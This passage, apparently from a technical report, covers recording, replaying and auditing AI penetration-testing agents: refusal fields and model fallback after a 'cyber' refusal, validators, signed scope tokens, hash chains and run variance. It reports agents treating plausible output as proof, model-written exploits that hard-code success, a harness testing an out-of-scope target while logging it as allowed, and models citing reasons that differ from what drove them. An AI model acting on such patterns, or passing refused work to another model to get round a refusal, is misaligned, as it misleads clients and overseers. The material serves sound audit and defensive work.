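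Every event needs a number, a start and end time, and a link to the event that led to it. For a model call, the harness stores the full request and the raw response. For a tool call, it stores the tool's name, the arguments, the output and any error. Luan and colleagues save the order of events separately from the dependencies between them. When agents work in parallel, several orders can fit the same dependencies, so the dependencies alone are not enough to recover the order that occurred.

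Each retry should have its own entry, so that a later success does not hide an earlier failure. A missing result must also look different from an empty one. Otherwise, if the harness loses a scan's output, a reader could wrongly conclude that the scan found no open ports. The harness in *Replayable Financial Agents* rewrote some logs and put empty lists where the tool outputs belonged, so those records could no longer be used to check whether the agent's conclusions had any support.

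Refusals need their own field because they don't arrive as errors. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the Claude interface returns a refusal as a successful response with "refusal" as its stop reason and usually a category such as "cyber". Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that monitoring based only on error rates will miss refusals. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains an evaluation harness called Inspect, and AISI's *Fallbacks* notes that a refused task typically scores zero, which looks exactly like a real failure. Inspect can be set to mark the task as an error instead.

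A developer can also let another model answer when the first one refuses. The response then names the model that answered, but later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the second model for about an hour, without a new refusal to alert the tester. A run that the tester labels "Fable 5" could therefore contain many decisions by Opus 4.8. Inspect logs the model that served each call, and other harnesses should do the same. A record of the first such switch in an invented run might look like this:

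```json
{
  "run": "lab-2026-11-17-03",
  "event": 212,
  "follows": 211,
  "attempt": 1,
  "type": "model_call",
  "purpose": "choose_next_command",
  "started": "2026-11-17T14:03:22.418Z",
  "ended": "2026-11-17T14:03:31.006Z",
  "model_requested": "claude-fable-5",
  "model_served": "claude-opus-4-8",
  "refusal": {"model": "claude-fable-5", "category": "cyber"},
  "settings_sent": {"max_tokens": 4096},
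  "request_file": "0212-request.json",
  "response_file": "0212-response.json",
  "stop_reason": "tool_use",
  "proposed_command": "nmap -sV -p- 10.0.5.12"
}
```

Event 211 is the tool output the model had just read. Event 213 would be the mediator's decision on the proposed scan, and event 214 the scan itself. The settings contain no temperature because the harness did not send one. The request and response are in separate files because a single request late in a run can be hundreds of pages long.

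### How a replay works

The system that Luan and colleagues built, SymTrace, has a snapshot mode and a replay mode. In snapshot mode, it saves every model and tool interaction as the agents work, then bundles these records with the task, the starting state and the configuration. A replay proceeds as follows:

1. The tester restores the starting state and starts the harness's ordinary code.
2. When the code requests a model response or a tool result, SymTrace intercepts the request.
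3. It compares the request with the recorded one at the same position, after converting both to a standard form so that trivial differences in formatting don't count.
4. If the two match, it returns the stored result. The code processes this result as if it were new, which leads to the next request.
5. If they differ, it stops and reports the position. It does not look further down the log for a record that fits.
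6. At a point the tester has chosen, it can switch to the live model and live tools.

Suppose a tester rewrites the code that summarises scan results and accidentally drops ports above 8000. The replay returns the stored scan output, the code summarises it, and the next request to the model lacks the recorded line about port 8443. The replay stops at this mismatch, so the fault must lie in the code that ran between the scan and that request. A re-run might have diverged there for several other reasons.

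Some replay features do not follow these steps. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for AI agents with five replay modes, three of which execute nothing. One of these three, "exact", only reports whether the record contains the fixed environment and seeds needed for an exact repetition. The "mocked" mode is the closest to the procedure above.

A replay that takes every result from the log can't test new code inside a tool, because that code never runs. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) solves this by taking some results from the record and running the rest live. For example, a team could take a recorded incident in which an agent attacked an outside system, feed the same model outputs to a new mediator, and see whether it blocks the command.

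Chawla and Koul tried the method on six recorded failures, and in all six the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code. They then deliberately damaged the corrected tools in various ways. Their tests caught every change that let the unsafe action through, while tests that replaced every component with stored results caught none. Full replay gave identical results in 20 repetitions without calling a model. However, the recorded model responses were simulated, so the experiment supports the replay mechanism but doesn't show that a recorder captures everything in a real test. Recording added 23 microseconds to each interaction, which is too little to justify leaving it out.

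### How closely replays match the original

Replaying stored outputs is reliable almost by design, but fidelity is harder to achieve when the model has to choose its actions again from a recorded point. *Causal Agent Replay* reports an action-match rate, which is how often the replayed actions agree with the recorded ones. The paper gives no figure for any hosted model, so testers have to measure the rate for their own set-up. As with the κ^L bound, few long runs match completely even when the rate per action is high.

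The tool's main purpose is to find the step that caused a failure. It holds the run fixed up to a certain step, has the model choose again there many times, and counts how often the failure recurs. An early, irrelevant step can appear important because everything after it also changes. The tool therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which a new choice still makes a clear difference.

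When a failure requires two wrong steps, the tool divides the blame between them. In an artificial test, each of two steps went wrong 30% of the time when chosen again, and the run failed only if both did. The probability of failure was therefore 0.09 with new choices and 1 with the recorded ones, a difference of 0.91. The tool assigned 0.44 to one step, 0.45 to the other and almost nothing to an irrelevant third. The method was demonstrated only with simulated tools and does not cover tools with real side effects. Most actions in a penetration test have side effects, so a tester would need a copy of the target that can be reset before each new choice.

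Luan and colleagues provide the most extensive figures, from 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on web tasks. They tried to reproduce each failure three times by re-running the whole task, and three times by replaying the run up to the failing step and then continuing live.

| Method | Attempts that reproduced the failure | Failures reproduced in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete re-run | 68.0% | 41.4% |
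| Replay, then live | 80.8% | 52.4% |

The replayed part matched the record in every case, so the remaining differences arose at or after the failing step, or in the judging. In one case, three identical histories led to three different answers. In another, Wikipedia returned a page during the original run but a "too many requests" error during the replay. A language model judged whether two failures were the same. Luan and colleagues audited 72 judgements and confirmed five errors. In all five, the judge had rejected a real reproduction, so the true reproduction rates may be slightly higher.

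Replay helped more when it covered more of the run. In 71% of cases it reused only two or three steps, and its advantage was about 10 percentage points. When it reused at least nine steps, the advantage was 26 points. Replay might help even more in penetration tests, which can have hundreds of steps, but results from web tasks aren't reliable evidence of that.

When a re-run succeeds after a change to the harness, the model may only have made a luckier choice, and the change may not have fixed the fault. Unguided re-runs, with no repair at all, succeeded within three attempts for 6.9% of the failures. One re-run produced the correct share of snowy New Year's Eves in Chicago even though the agents still had not obtained the data and admitted relying on general weather patterns instead. Replaying the run up to the fault and applying the change there is a fairer test.

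### What to compare between two recorded runs

*Replayable Financial Agents* compares recorded re-runs by the final decision, the set of tools the agent called, and the order of those calls. The cases are invented compliance alerts and data errors, and a case counts as agreement only if all its runs match.

| Model and task | Runs per case | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
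| Claude Sonnet 4, data errors | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, compliance alerts | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, compliance alerts | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |

With data errors, Sonnet usually reached the same decision through different steps. In one case, all three runs quarantined a record with a negative price, but only the first also called the tool that alerts a human. Similarly, two runs of a security test might report the same weak password when only one of them had logged in with it, and the client would want to know about that login.

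Runs with the same tool calls can still reach different decisions. In three compliance cases, GPT-OSS made the same sequence of tool calls on every run, but its decision changed. Another model scored 100% on both tool measures because it never used its tools, and two empty lists always match.

The number of runs also affects the figures. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time. GPT-OSS therefore faced a stricter test than Sonnet. None of the three levels includes the arguments, so a comparison of security runs also has to check each command's target.

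### Two security harnesses built for inspection

Cochise labels every model call with its purpose, such as "planner_task_selection", and records the input, output, reasoning and cached tokens separately. A reader can then see what share of the tokens went to changing the plan, or whether most of the reasoning tokens went to recovering from failed commands. The planner also labels each task with a category from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, which makes it easier to compare runs that used different commands for the same purpose.

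Happe and Cito released logs of attacks on Game of Active Directory, a practice network of five Windows servers. Running the network takes at least 32–48 GB of memory and about 190 GB of disk space, so many students and researchers can't repeat the attacks. They can still use the logs and the viewer to follow how the plan changed and see what each command returned.

*ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes a system that produces a more interpreted record. An Attacker agent and a Defender agent take turns on a Windows server. In each round, the Attacker carries out an action, and the Defender looks for it in the logs of Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that records activity such as new processes. A third agent, the Judge, decides which side won the round and updates a shared record of the situation. If the Defender detected the attack, the Attacker's planner receives the reason for the ruling and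 changes its approach. At the end, the Judge writes a report in a structure based on STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about threats.

The Attacker uses a library of 775 actions, each listed with the conditions it requires and its expected effects. Before an action runs, ordinary code checks its fixed requirements, such as the necessary privileges. An auditor can therefore see what the agent did and why the action was possible at that point.

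Zheng and Zhu tested ZERO-APT in five scenarios with three strengths of defence. It succeeded in 79% of attacks, compared with 39% for PentestGPT and 22% for Aurora, which plans the whole attack in advance. They also scored how well each step followed from earlier ones. Aurora scored higher than ZERO-APT, 0.93 to 0.86, but could not change its plans when the Defender reacted. Claude Code scored 0.52.

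The Judge's report is easier to read than thousands of commands, but it is still an agent's account of the run. An auditor should check it against the raw output and the Sysmon logs. The logs are especially valuable because they record the attack from the target's side, independently of the Attacker's account. A full replay would also need the stored model outputs of all three agents, because the Defender's detections and the Judge's rulings affect what the Attacker does next.

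### Limits of a recorded run

A replay shows what happened in one run but does not measure how likely it is to happen again. If the agent overlooked a flaw, every replay of the stored outputs will repeat the omission.

The model's reasoning may be missing from the log. Anthropic's interface can reject a prompt that asks the model to write out its internal reasoning, even if the prompt only requires a "reasoning" field in a tool call. Developers can request a summary instead, so the log for these models contains at most a shortened account. Even a complete account might not show why an agent acted. Zheng and Zhu, citing earlier research, note that models often give plausible reasons that differ from what drove the decision.

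Replaying a tool's stored response does not recreate the tool's effects on the target. Suppose an agent created an administrator account during the original run. The replay returns the stored message that the account exists, but the restored target has no such account. If the tester then switches to the live model, the next attempt to log in to the account will fail for a reason unrelated to the agent. To prevent this, the tester has to restore a snapshot from that point in the original run or create the account again, and neither may be possible on a client's live network.

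Comparing outputs won't always reveal differences between runs. In one of their AppWorld replays, Liu and Lu found that a call returned the same response in both runs but changed the database differently. The difference disappeared when they gave both runs the same random-number generator state. A security harness should therefore record the random state of its ordinary code as well as the model's seed, and compare the target's files or database where it can.

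A complete log is also dangerous to keep. Happe and Cito show a Cochise run in which the agent took over a domain controller, the server that manages a Windows network's accounts, and extracted all the user credentials stored on it. Because the harness saves all command output, the log of such a run contains those credentials. Anyone who steals the log may be able to enter the client's network without repeating the attack.

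Deleting the passwords would make the log safer but could break the replay, because later commands use them. One solution is to make a second copy that replaces each password with its own placeholder everywhere it appears, so that readers can still trace a password in a command to the output where the agent found it. The tester can share this copy for most reviews and keep the original encrypted, let only a few named people open it, and agree on a deletion date with the client. Auditors still need the original for a formal audit, because replacing the passwords changes the fingerprints in a hash chain.

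## Proving findings and protecting the log from alteration

A complete log shows how an agent reached a finding, but the client also needs to know whether the weakness exists. A tester can check this by reproducing the finding, even if the run that produced it can't be reproduced. Suppose an agent makes 300 decisions before it discovers that one customer of a web shop can read another's invoice by changing a number in the address. Another run might never find the flaw, but proving it takes only two requests, one from each customer's account, which a short script can repeat. The script doesn't sample from a model, so its result will stay the same until the shop changes.

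The proof is of limited use if the script doesn't test what the report claims, if the agent had no permission to access the shop, or if someone has since edited the log. Dos Santos addresses these problems with five assurance properties. Each is a requirement for the harness, with a test of whether it is met.

| Property | What the harness must do | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence grounding | Back every claim with a receipt that a procedure outside the model accepts | An invented transcript that matches no logged action must not lead to a confirmed finding |
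| Non-destructive claim reduction | Cut an overstated finding down to what the evidence supports, without deleting it | A proven flaw with unproven consequences stays in the report at a lower rating |
| Computed severity | Calculate severity from evidence, cap it by demonstrated impact and list potential impact separately | Two flaws of the same class with different demonstrated impact get different ratings |
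| Enforced authorisation | Check every action against a signed grant that the run can narrow but never widen | The harness refuses redirects out of scope and expired or altered grants |
| Tamper-evident accountability | Log every action in a hash chain and lodge its fingerprints elsewhere | A check detects removed, altered or reordered records, and a complete rewrite |

Dos Santos examined versions of PentestGPT and Cochise and found no claim to any of the five in either. One person, who also develops a competing harness, coded these results.

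### One finding, from receipt to severity

A receipt is raw evidence, such as an HTTP response, stored with its target, time, content fingerprint and a reference to the action that produced it. Suppose an agent adds a quotation mark to the username on a login page. An ordinary username gets the reply "wrong password", but the one with the quotation mark produces a database error. The agent then reports a critical flaw that lets an attacker copy and alter the whole customer database.

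The harness now applies a fixed procedure in which no model takes part:

1. It matches each receipt to a logged action against a target in scope, and drops any receipt it can't match.
2. It selects the validator for this class of weakness. If there is none, it marks the finding for review and never confirms it automatically.
3. It checks that all the required kinds of receipt are present. SQL injection requires a reproducible difference between an ordinary request and an attack.
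4. It rejects the finding if any receipt contradicts it.
5. It confirms the finding if the receipts pass the validator's test, and otherwise marks it for review.

NeuroSploit, dos Santos's open-source harness, has 27 validators of this kind. The validator for cross-site scripting, where an attacker's code runs in a visitor's browser, requires a browser to execute a marker that the harness chose. The validator for unauthorized access to customer data requires one customer's account to retrieve content that matches another customer's. It rejects a generic login page, which an agent might mistake for success.

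In the example, the database error recurs only when the input includes the quotation mark, so the validator confirms that user input can alter the query. But the agent has not read or changed any data. A component called the evidence prosecutor checks which sentence goes beyond the observations and whether the finding holds without it. It removes the sentence about the customer database and keeps the rest.

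For severity, the harness uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines ratings such as how easily an attacker can reach a flaw and how much data they could read. If this flaw let an attacker without an account read and change everything, it would score 9.1 out of 10. The harness then applies a cap:

| Demonstrated impact | Highest score allowed |
|---|---|
| Reached the flaw | 6.9 |
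| Read data | 8.9 |
| Wrote data | 9.4 |
| Ran code | 10.0 |
| Crossed into another security domain | 10.0 |

The demonstrated severity is min(9.1, 6.9) = 6.9, or medium. The report also lists the potential severity of 9.1, so the flaw doesn't look harmless just because a careful tester declined to copy customer data. If the agent then read one harmless row, the demonstrated severity would rise to 8.9.

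The published formula doesn't quite work. It uses the same score for both severities and requires a receipt for every rating, but an impact that nobody demonstrated can't have a receipt. In dos Santos's own example of a database error, all the impact ratings are "none", which gives a CVSS score of zero, while the potential severity uses different ratings. A harness therefore needs two sets of ratings, with the set for potential severity labelled as an estimate.

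### Exploits that succeed for the wrong reason

A script can report success every time without testing the flaw it names. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, ran all 102 cases of a benchmark of automatically built exploits for known vulnerabilities. Of 30 cases that had given a sign of success, 20 still reported success when Chen ran them against a patched version of the software. In a separate check on 19 cases, seven reported success with harmless input. Only two cases passed every check, although Chen had not completed all the checks for every case.

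One script presented as reproducing a flaw in how the encryption library OpenSSL handles a malformed message actually called a function with an empty argument, which crashes any version of the library. In the opposite error, an exploit for the logging library Log4j ran code on its target, but the script reported failure because it checked for a file that the exploit never created.

These rates come from one benchmark and may not hold elsewhere, but other projects have had the same problem. *PoC-Gym* (2026) reports that in tests on 20 known vulnerabilities, model-written Java exploits often looked valid when they ran but had hard-coded the result or simulated the vulnerability. *VAST* (2026), which presents a set of practice environments for attack agents, reports withdrawing seven topics after an audit and warns that a working reference exploit doesn't prove that an environment contains the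 claimed flaw.

A validator needs at least one negative control, such as the same request with harmless input, which should not produce the sign of success. A patched copy of the target is a stronger control, but a client's live network rarely has one. The tester can instead rerun the validator after the client repairs the flaw. If it still reports success, either the repair failed or the validator never tested the flaw, and the tester has to find out which before blaming the client's developers.

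### Proofs that require a secret

Another safeguard is to require evidence that a script can't fake. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) uses small trusted programs called oracles, each of which tests for one thing an attacker might be able to do. To test whether an exploit can read files, the oracle generates a random secret, stores it in a protected file on the target and accepts the proof only if it returns the secret. To test whether an exploit can run code, the oracle leaves a script on the target that writes the secret to a certain place when run, then checks whether the secret has appeared there.

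One oracle can verify many kinds of flaw. The code-execution oracle covers nine of the ten classes of weakness that attackers exploited most in 2025. People can then thoroughly review a few oracles and testing environments instead of judging every finding. However, the tester has to plant a secret on the target, which is easy on a laboratory copy but requires the client's help on a live system. The oracles also don't yet cover cross-site scripting.

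### The signed scope token

Proof that a flaw exists doesn't show that the agent was allowed to look for it. The mediator checks each action against the scope, and a signed token lets an auditor check where that scope came from. Dos Santos's token lists the client, the operator, the engagement, the harness that may use it, the permitted addresses, the riskiest permitted kind of action, and the start and end times. It also contains a single-use number to prevent the token from being reused. Any change to these fields invalidates the signature.

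Before each action, the harness verifies the token's signature, dates and one-time number, and confirms that the token names this harness. It then checks that both the token and the harness's local settings allow the action on the intended target. The agent can work within a smaller scope than the one allowed, but nothing it reads or concludes during the run can enlarge the allowed scope.

NeuroSploit signs tokens with a secret that the client and the testing firm share. Either could have created a token, so it doesn't prove that the client agreed. Dos Santos recommends signing with a private key that only the client holds. The harness would hold the matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them.

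A signed agreement can still be vague. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) gives the example of a letter that permits read-only web requests to all subdomains of example.com but leaves open whether the agent may follow a redirect to another domain. The paper translates such patterns into rules about concrete addresses and ports, which a program can enforce. The harness must still check the address at the moment of connection, because an authorised name can start pointing to a different machine during a run. Dos Santos's tests for the token include this case, along with addresses written in unusual notation to get past a filter.

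### A three-record hash chain

In a hash chain, each record's fingerprint depends on the record's content and on the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is the record, hᵢ is its fingerprint, ‖ means joining two pieces of data, and H is a function that turns data of any length into a short number. Real logs usually use SHA-256 for H. To show the principle with a much simpler rule, we can multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the last number of the target's address, and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from 500.

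| Record | Logged action | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scan 10.0.5.12 | 7 × 500 + 12 = 3,512 | 512 |
| 2 | Log in to 10.0.5.40 | 7 × 512 + 40 = 3,624 | 624 |
| 3 | Copy a file from 10.0.5.12 | 7 × 624 + 12 = 4,380 | 380 |

Suppose 10.0.5.40 was out of scope, and someone at the testing firm changes the address in record 2 to 10.0.5.14. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 7 × 512 + 14 = 3,598, so the fingerprint should be 598, but the log contains 624. If the forger also changes 624 to 598, the mismatch moves to record 3, whose fingerprint should now be 198 but is still 380.

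The forger can then correct record 3 too. The log now contains 512, 598 and 198, every calculation works, and the chain looks intact. SHA-256 makes it practically impossible to find a different record with the same fingerprint, but it doesn't prevent this forgery, because anyone who can rewrite the whole log can quickly recalculate all the fingerprints.

The tester can defend against this by storing the latest fingerprint where the forger can't change it, which dos Santos calls external anchoring. The tester could send it to the client, obtain a trusted timestamp for it, or write it to storage that doesn't allow changes. If the client holds the fingerprint 380, they can tell that a log ending in 198 is not the original.

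The client should also receive the number of records. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening tool for genetic designs, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If someone deletes record 3 from the example, the remaining records still pass, and only the count or the anchored fingerprint reveals the deletion. Someone can also rewrite records made since the tester last sent a fingerprint, so sending one every ten minutes leaves up to ten minutes of records open to alteration.

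Keeping the chain intact can conflict with a promise to delete captured passwords. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that calculates each record's fingerprint from digests of the contents and stores the encrypted contents separately. The operator can erase the contents after an agreed period, and the chain still passes verification. An auditor can then confirm that the harness made a certain decision, but can no longer read all the material behind it.

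A chain cannot reveal an action that the harness never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which anchors the logs of AI agents on a blockchain, lists completeness as a non-goal because the recorder protects only the events that reach it.

### What the tests on NeuroSploit found

Dos Santos tested the token and the chain on one fixed version of NeuroSploit. The harness refused a token with altered contents and one signed with the wrong key, and flagged an expired one. When the local settings included a host outside the grant, the harness removed that host from the scope. But when the main target was outside the grant, the harness ran reconnaissance on it anyway and logged the start of the test as allowed.

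This gap is serious because the missing check would catch an operator's mistake in typing the main address. The audit log doesn't reveal the mistake either, because it records the unauthorised test as allowed, and the chain then protects that wrong entry from alteration. The harness should compare the main target with the token before it does anything else.

The chain passed automated tests for altered and removed records, and it logged refusals as well as actions. External anchoring was designed but not built, so a rewrite of the whole chain would have gone undetected. Dos Santos rates both properties as only partly met.

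An older NeuroSploit run against a public practice website produced evidence that looks better than it is. In about three and a half hours, NeuroSploit reported 27 findings, including one critical and six high-severity findings. The archive contains receipts, screenshots and 32 proof scripts, but no scope token or audit log for the run. The CVSS field is empty in all 27 findings, and nobody saved the model version, temperature, seed or number of model votes.

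The run can't be repeated under the same conditions, although anyone with permission can still try the proof scripts while the site exists. The archive also includes an audit log from a separate test, which readers could mistake for the log of this run. Dos Santos published a fingerprint of the archive, which lets readers check that they have the same files but not how the run produced them. The site is well known, so the model may have read about its flaws in training.

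NeuroSploit scheduled 245 agents, the same number as in the archived run, against a sister site known to contain SQL injection, but did not confirm any findings.

### Fewer false findings, more missed ones

The runs would have given a client an empty report about a vulnerable website. Dos Santos takes this as a sign that strict evidence rules reduce false findings but miss more real weaknesses. The SQL-injection validator needs a reproducible difference between two requests, and the runs ended before any agent had produced one. That points at least as much to the planner as to the rules, because the planner keeps an agent observing as long as the expected gain from more information exceeds that from an attack. The validator never received evidence it could accept or reject, so a better planner might have found the flaw without looser rules.

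The trade-off also appears in larger scans. Shakevsky and colleagues scanned 50 widely used open-source projects and found 17,574 candidate weaknesses. Their oracles accepted proofs for 510. The researchers state that a rejected proof shows only that that proof failed, so an unknown number of the other candidates may be exploitable. The share of candidates with accepted proofs ranged from 3 of 3,828 in the operating system FreeBSD to 32 of 98 in the web server Tomcat. FreeBSD might have attracted more false alarms, or its flaws might be harder to exploit, but we can't tell which from the counts alone.

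Commercial figures have the same limitation. According to Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026), the security firm Theori reduced 8,827 detections in AI-written apps to 434 by merging duplicates and building exploits for the rest. The shorter list is more useful to developers, but the reduction doesn't show how many real flaws Theori discarded. In a survey of about 450 security professionals by the testing company Cobalt, 78% said fully automated scanning tools had missed critical vulnerabilities (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds*). Cobalt has a commercial interest in that answer, and the survey didn't measure how many flaws the tools missed.

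A tester can reduce the harm by listing unconfirmed findings separately, with the reason each one failed validation, so that a person can follow up the most worrying ones. The tester should also measure the miss rate on practice targets with known flaws. Dos Santos proposes at least three runs on each of three to five such targets, and further runs with each check switched off in turn. Without the miss rate, a client can't tell whether "no confirmed findings" means that the system is secure or that the validator rejected real flaws.

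### When the target's evidence misleads

Both agents and validators rely on the target's responses. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when those responses are false. A proxy was placed between the agent and Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable practice website. The site processed every request normally, but in half of the runs the proxy changed certain responses before the agent saw them. The experiment covered five models and 225 matched pairs of runs. A run counted as successful only if the agent obtained real evidence of the flaw and reported it with support from the log.

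| Flaw | What the proxy changed | Success with true responses | Success with false responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Every successful attack of certain kinds looked like a failed login or an empty search | 44% | 0% |
| Reading another customer's basket | The first two reads showed what looked like the agent's own, empty basket | 45% | 40% |
| Password hash inside a login token | The first token lacked the hash | 84% | 59% |

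In the SQL-injection runs, the agents took more actions but made no progress. The median run had 14 more than its honest counterpart, nine of them repetitions. In 19 of 75 runs, the agent tried a different kind of attack or another way to check, but none obtained proof. An attack written with a different character encoding would have passed the proxy unchanged and could have proved the flaw. In a separate set of 18 pairs with twice the time, false responses still kept the agents from establishing the flaw.

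However, the proxy falsified the SQL-injection responses throughout the run, while for the other two flaws it stopped after one or two changes, so an agent could recover by trying again. The experiment shows that persistent deception can defeat these agents within 40 tool calls, but it doesn't show that SQL injection is harder to verify than the other flaws.

A fixed validator behind the same proxy would probably have failed too, because the attack and the ordinary request would have produced the same reply. A firewall that replaces database errors with a standard page could cause a similar miss, even if no one intended to deceive. The validator therefore needs a second source of evidence about the target, such as the client's database log, which would show the altered query. A high action count is also poor evidence that an agent tested something thoroughly.

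### Who decides whether an attack worked

The review of 111 studies that Markovic describes warns against letting one model both carry out an action and judge whether it succeeded. The reviewers found that agents often treat plausible output as proof, and they want a separate person or system to check the effects. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) describes the same problem in a criminal campaign. The attackers' agents produced 230 findings but stole no cryptocurrency, partly because they sometimes mistook a successful response from a web service for a successful theft.

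Adding a second model to check findings may not help much. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes a harness with a scope token and hash chain like dos Santos's, in which models voted on findings and a prosecutor graded them. The voting model agreed with its own account of events, and the prosecutor based severity on the class of weakness instead of the evidence. NeuroSploit also uses model votes, but only on findings that have passed the fixed validators, which limits the effect of a bad vote.

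*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects and using the lowest of the three as the overall grade.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technology shared with the audited agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Same model, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
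| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, but some shared tools or hosting | Ordinary provider logs |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited party pays | Different model, vendor and tools | Signed logs with fingerprints lodged elsewhere |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays | No shared AI component, or fixed checks that anyone can reproduce | Records from a protected environment that can prove which code it ran |

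Suppose a testing firm has a second team check an agent's findings with the same model, using ordinary logs. The grades are 1, 0 and 1, so the overall grade is 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander's mathematical model considers four classes of fault. It gives such an audit a 5.9% chance of catching and reporting a fault the agent missed if the fault is in either of two classes, and no chance if it is in the other two. These figures are calculated from assumed values, not measured.

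More reviewers help little if they tend to make the same mistakes. If n reviewers have a correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Earlier research had found that nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. The judges in that research were rating text, so the figure may differ for security findings, but it is a reason to prefer fixed checks to a larger panel of models.

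A client should ask for all three grades, because the lowest grade alone can hide useful differences. An external firm that uses the same model as the agent but has anchored logs gets 2, 0 and 2, so its overall grade is 0, the same as that of an agent that audits itself. But in Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, the firm has a 90% chance of catching and reporting an operator who rewrote the log, while self-review has no chance.

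Fixed validators can score 3 for technology only if they also have their own source of data. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that a checker that reads the same records through the same connection is affected by any faults in that connection. A validator behind the ATOBench proxy would have this problem.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also separate the integrity of a record from its coverage. In one collection of data from public web addresses, the operators had to exclude 82 addresses because their program might have read only part of the response. In 74 of those cases, the stored response was exactly as long as the program's size limit. A truncated response still has a valid fingerprint, and anchoring that fingerprint doesn't restore the missing part. They therefore want every important record to show whether the observation finished, what it covered and what it left out. In a penetration test, the mediator's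 "bounded by time" label provides part of this information.

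## Repeating runs and reporting how much they differ

Even if a finding is proven and its log is intact, it comes from a single run, and another run might have missed it. To measure how much chance affects the results, a tester has to run the agent several times under the same conditions and report how much the results vary. The number of runs and the statistic to report depend on what the client or evaluator wants to know.

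### How much coding agents vary

Some of the most detailed figures on this variation come from coding tasks rather than attack tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) used SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair 500 reported faults in open-source software and automated tests check each repair. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 trajectories.

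Most researchers publish the score from one run per task. In these experiments, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 31.4% of tasks on average in the simpler harness, but individual runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. A developer who compared a weak run of an old version with a strong run of a new one could report a gain of three points when nothing had improved. Publishing only the best of ten runs would also inflate the score, by about 2.3 points on average at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points.

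Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation in any combination and increased it in several. It also lowered DeepSWE's average in the simpler harness from 31.4% to 20.4%, although it made no significant difference to Devstral-2, the largest of the three models. A tester who chooses temperature zero for repeatability may therefore get a weaker agent that varies just as much.

The runs diverged almost at once. For DeepSWE, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at its usual temperature and 56 at temperature zero. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens, then used slightly different wording about how to look for a piece of code. One run searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

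These figures don't transfer directly to penetration tests. The models are much less capable than those of late 2026, and many security harnesses summarise the agent's history, which neither of these harnesses did. The scores also average over 500 tasks, which evens out much of the random variation. If an agent has a 50% chance on each of 40 tasks, the standard deviation of its score is √(40 × 0.25)/40, or 7.9 points, about five times the median that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. Small security benchmarks should therefore produce noisier scores than this coding benchmark.

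### Repeated runs of security agents

*AutoPenBench* included an early consistency test in 2024. Its developers fixed the seed, set the temperature to zero and had an agent based on GPT-4o attempt two tasks ten times each. In the easier task, the agent had to guess a weak password for an account that could act as administrator. It succeeded every time, but needed between 2 and 14 steps to get into the machine. In the harder task, it had to find and exploit a misconfigured scheduled job that ran with administrator rights. It got into the machine in all ten runs but exploited the job in only four.

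The paper also reports that the agent detected the flaw in only three of those ten runs, which is odd because an agent normally has to detect a flaw before exploiting it. The low count may be a labelling error, since a language model matched the agent's commands to the stages of the attack, with manual corrections. Recording results by stage is still useful, because here it shows that the runs differed after the break-in, not before.

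Newer models vary too. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, used 400 cases to test how well agents resist an attacker's instructions hidden in one of their tools. When they repeated identical runs through Google's public service, the outcome changed in 13.8% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. On 35 cases from another benchmark, AgentDojo, neither model's outcomes changed. The variation evidently depends on the task, so testers can't apply a figure from one benchmark to another.

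### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers summarise repeated runs with two measures that have confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent runs, but only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five. The first figure matters to an attacker who can keep trying, but a defence has to work every time, so a defender needs the second. For example, an agent that resists an attack 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of resisting ten in a row. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the security of agents that deal with users and other agents, reports pass^k, the probability of succeeding in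 all k runs, alongside the share of attacks that succeed.

In practice p is unknown. With m recorded runs, of which c succeeded, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate the two measures for each task as

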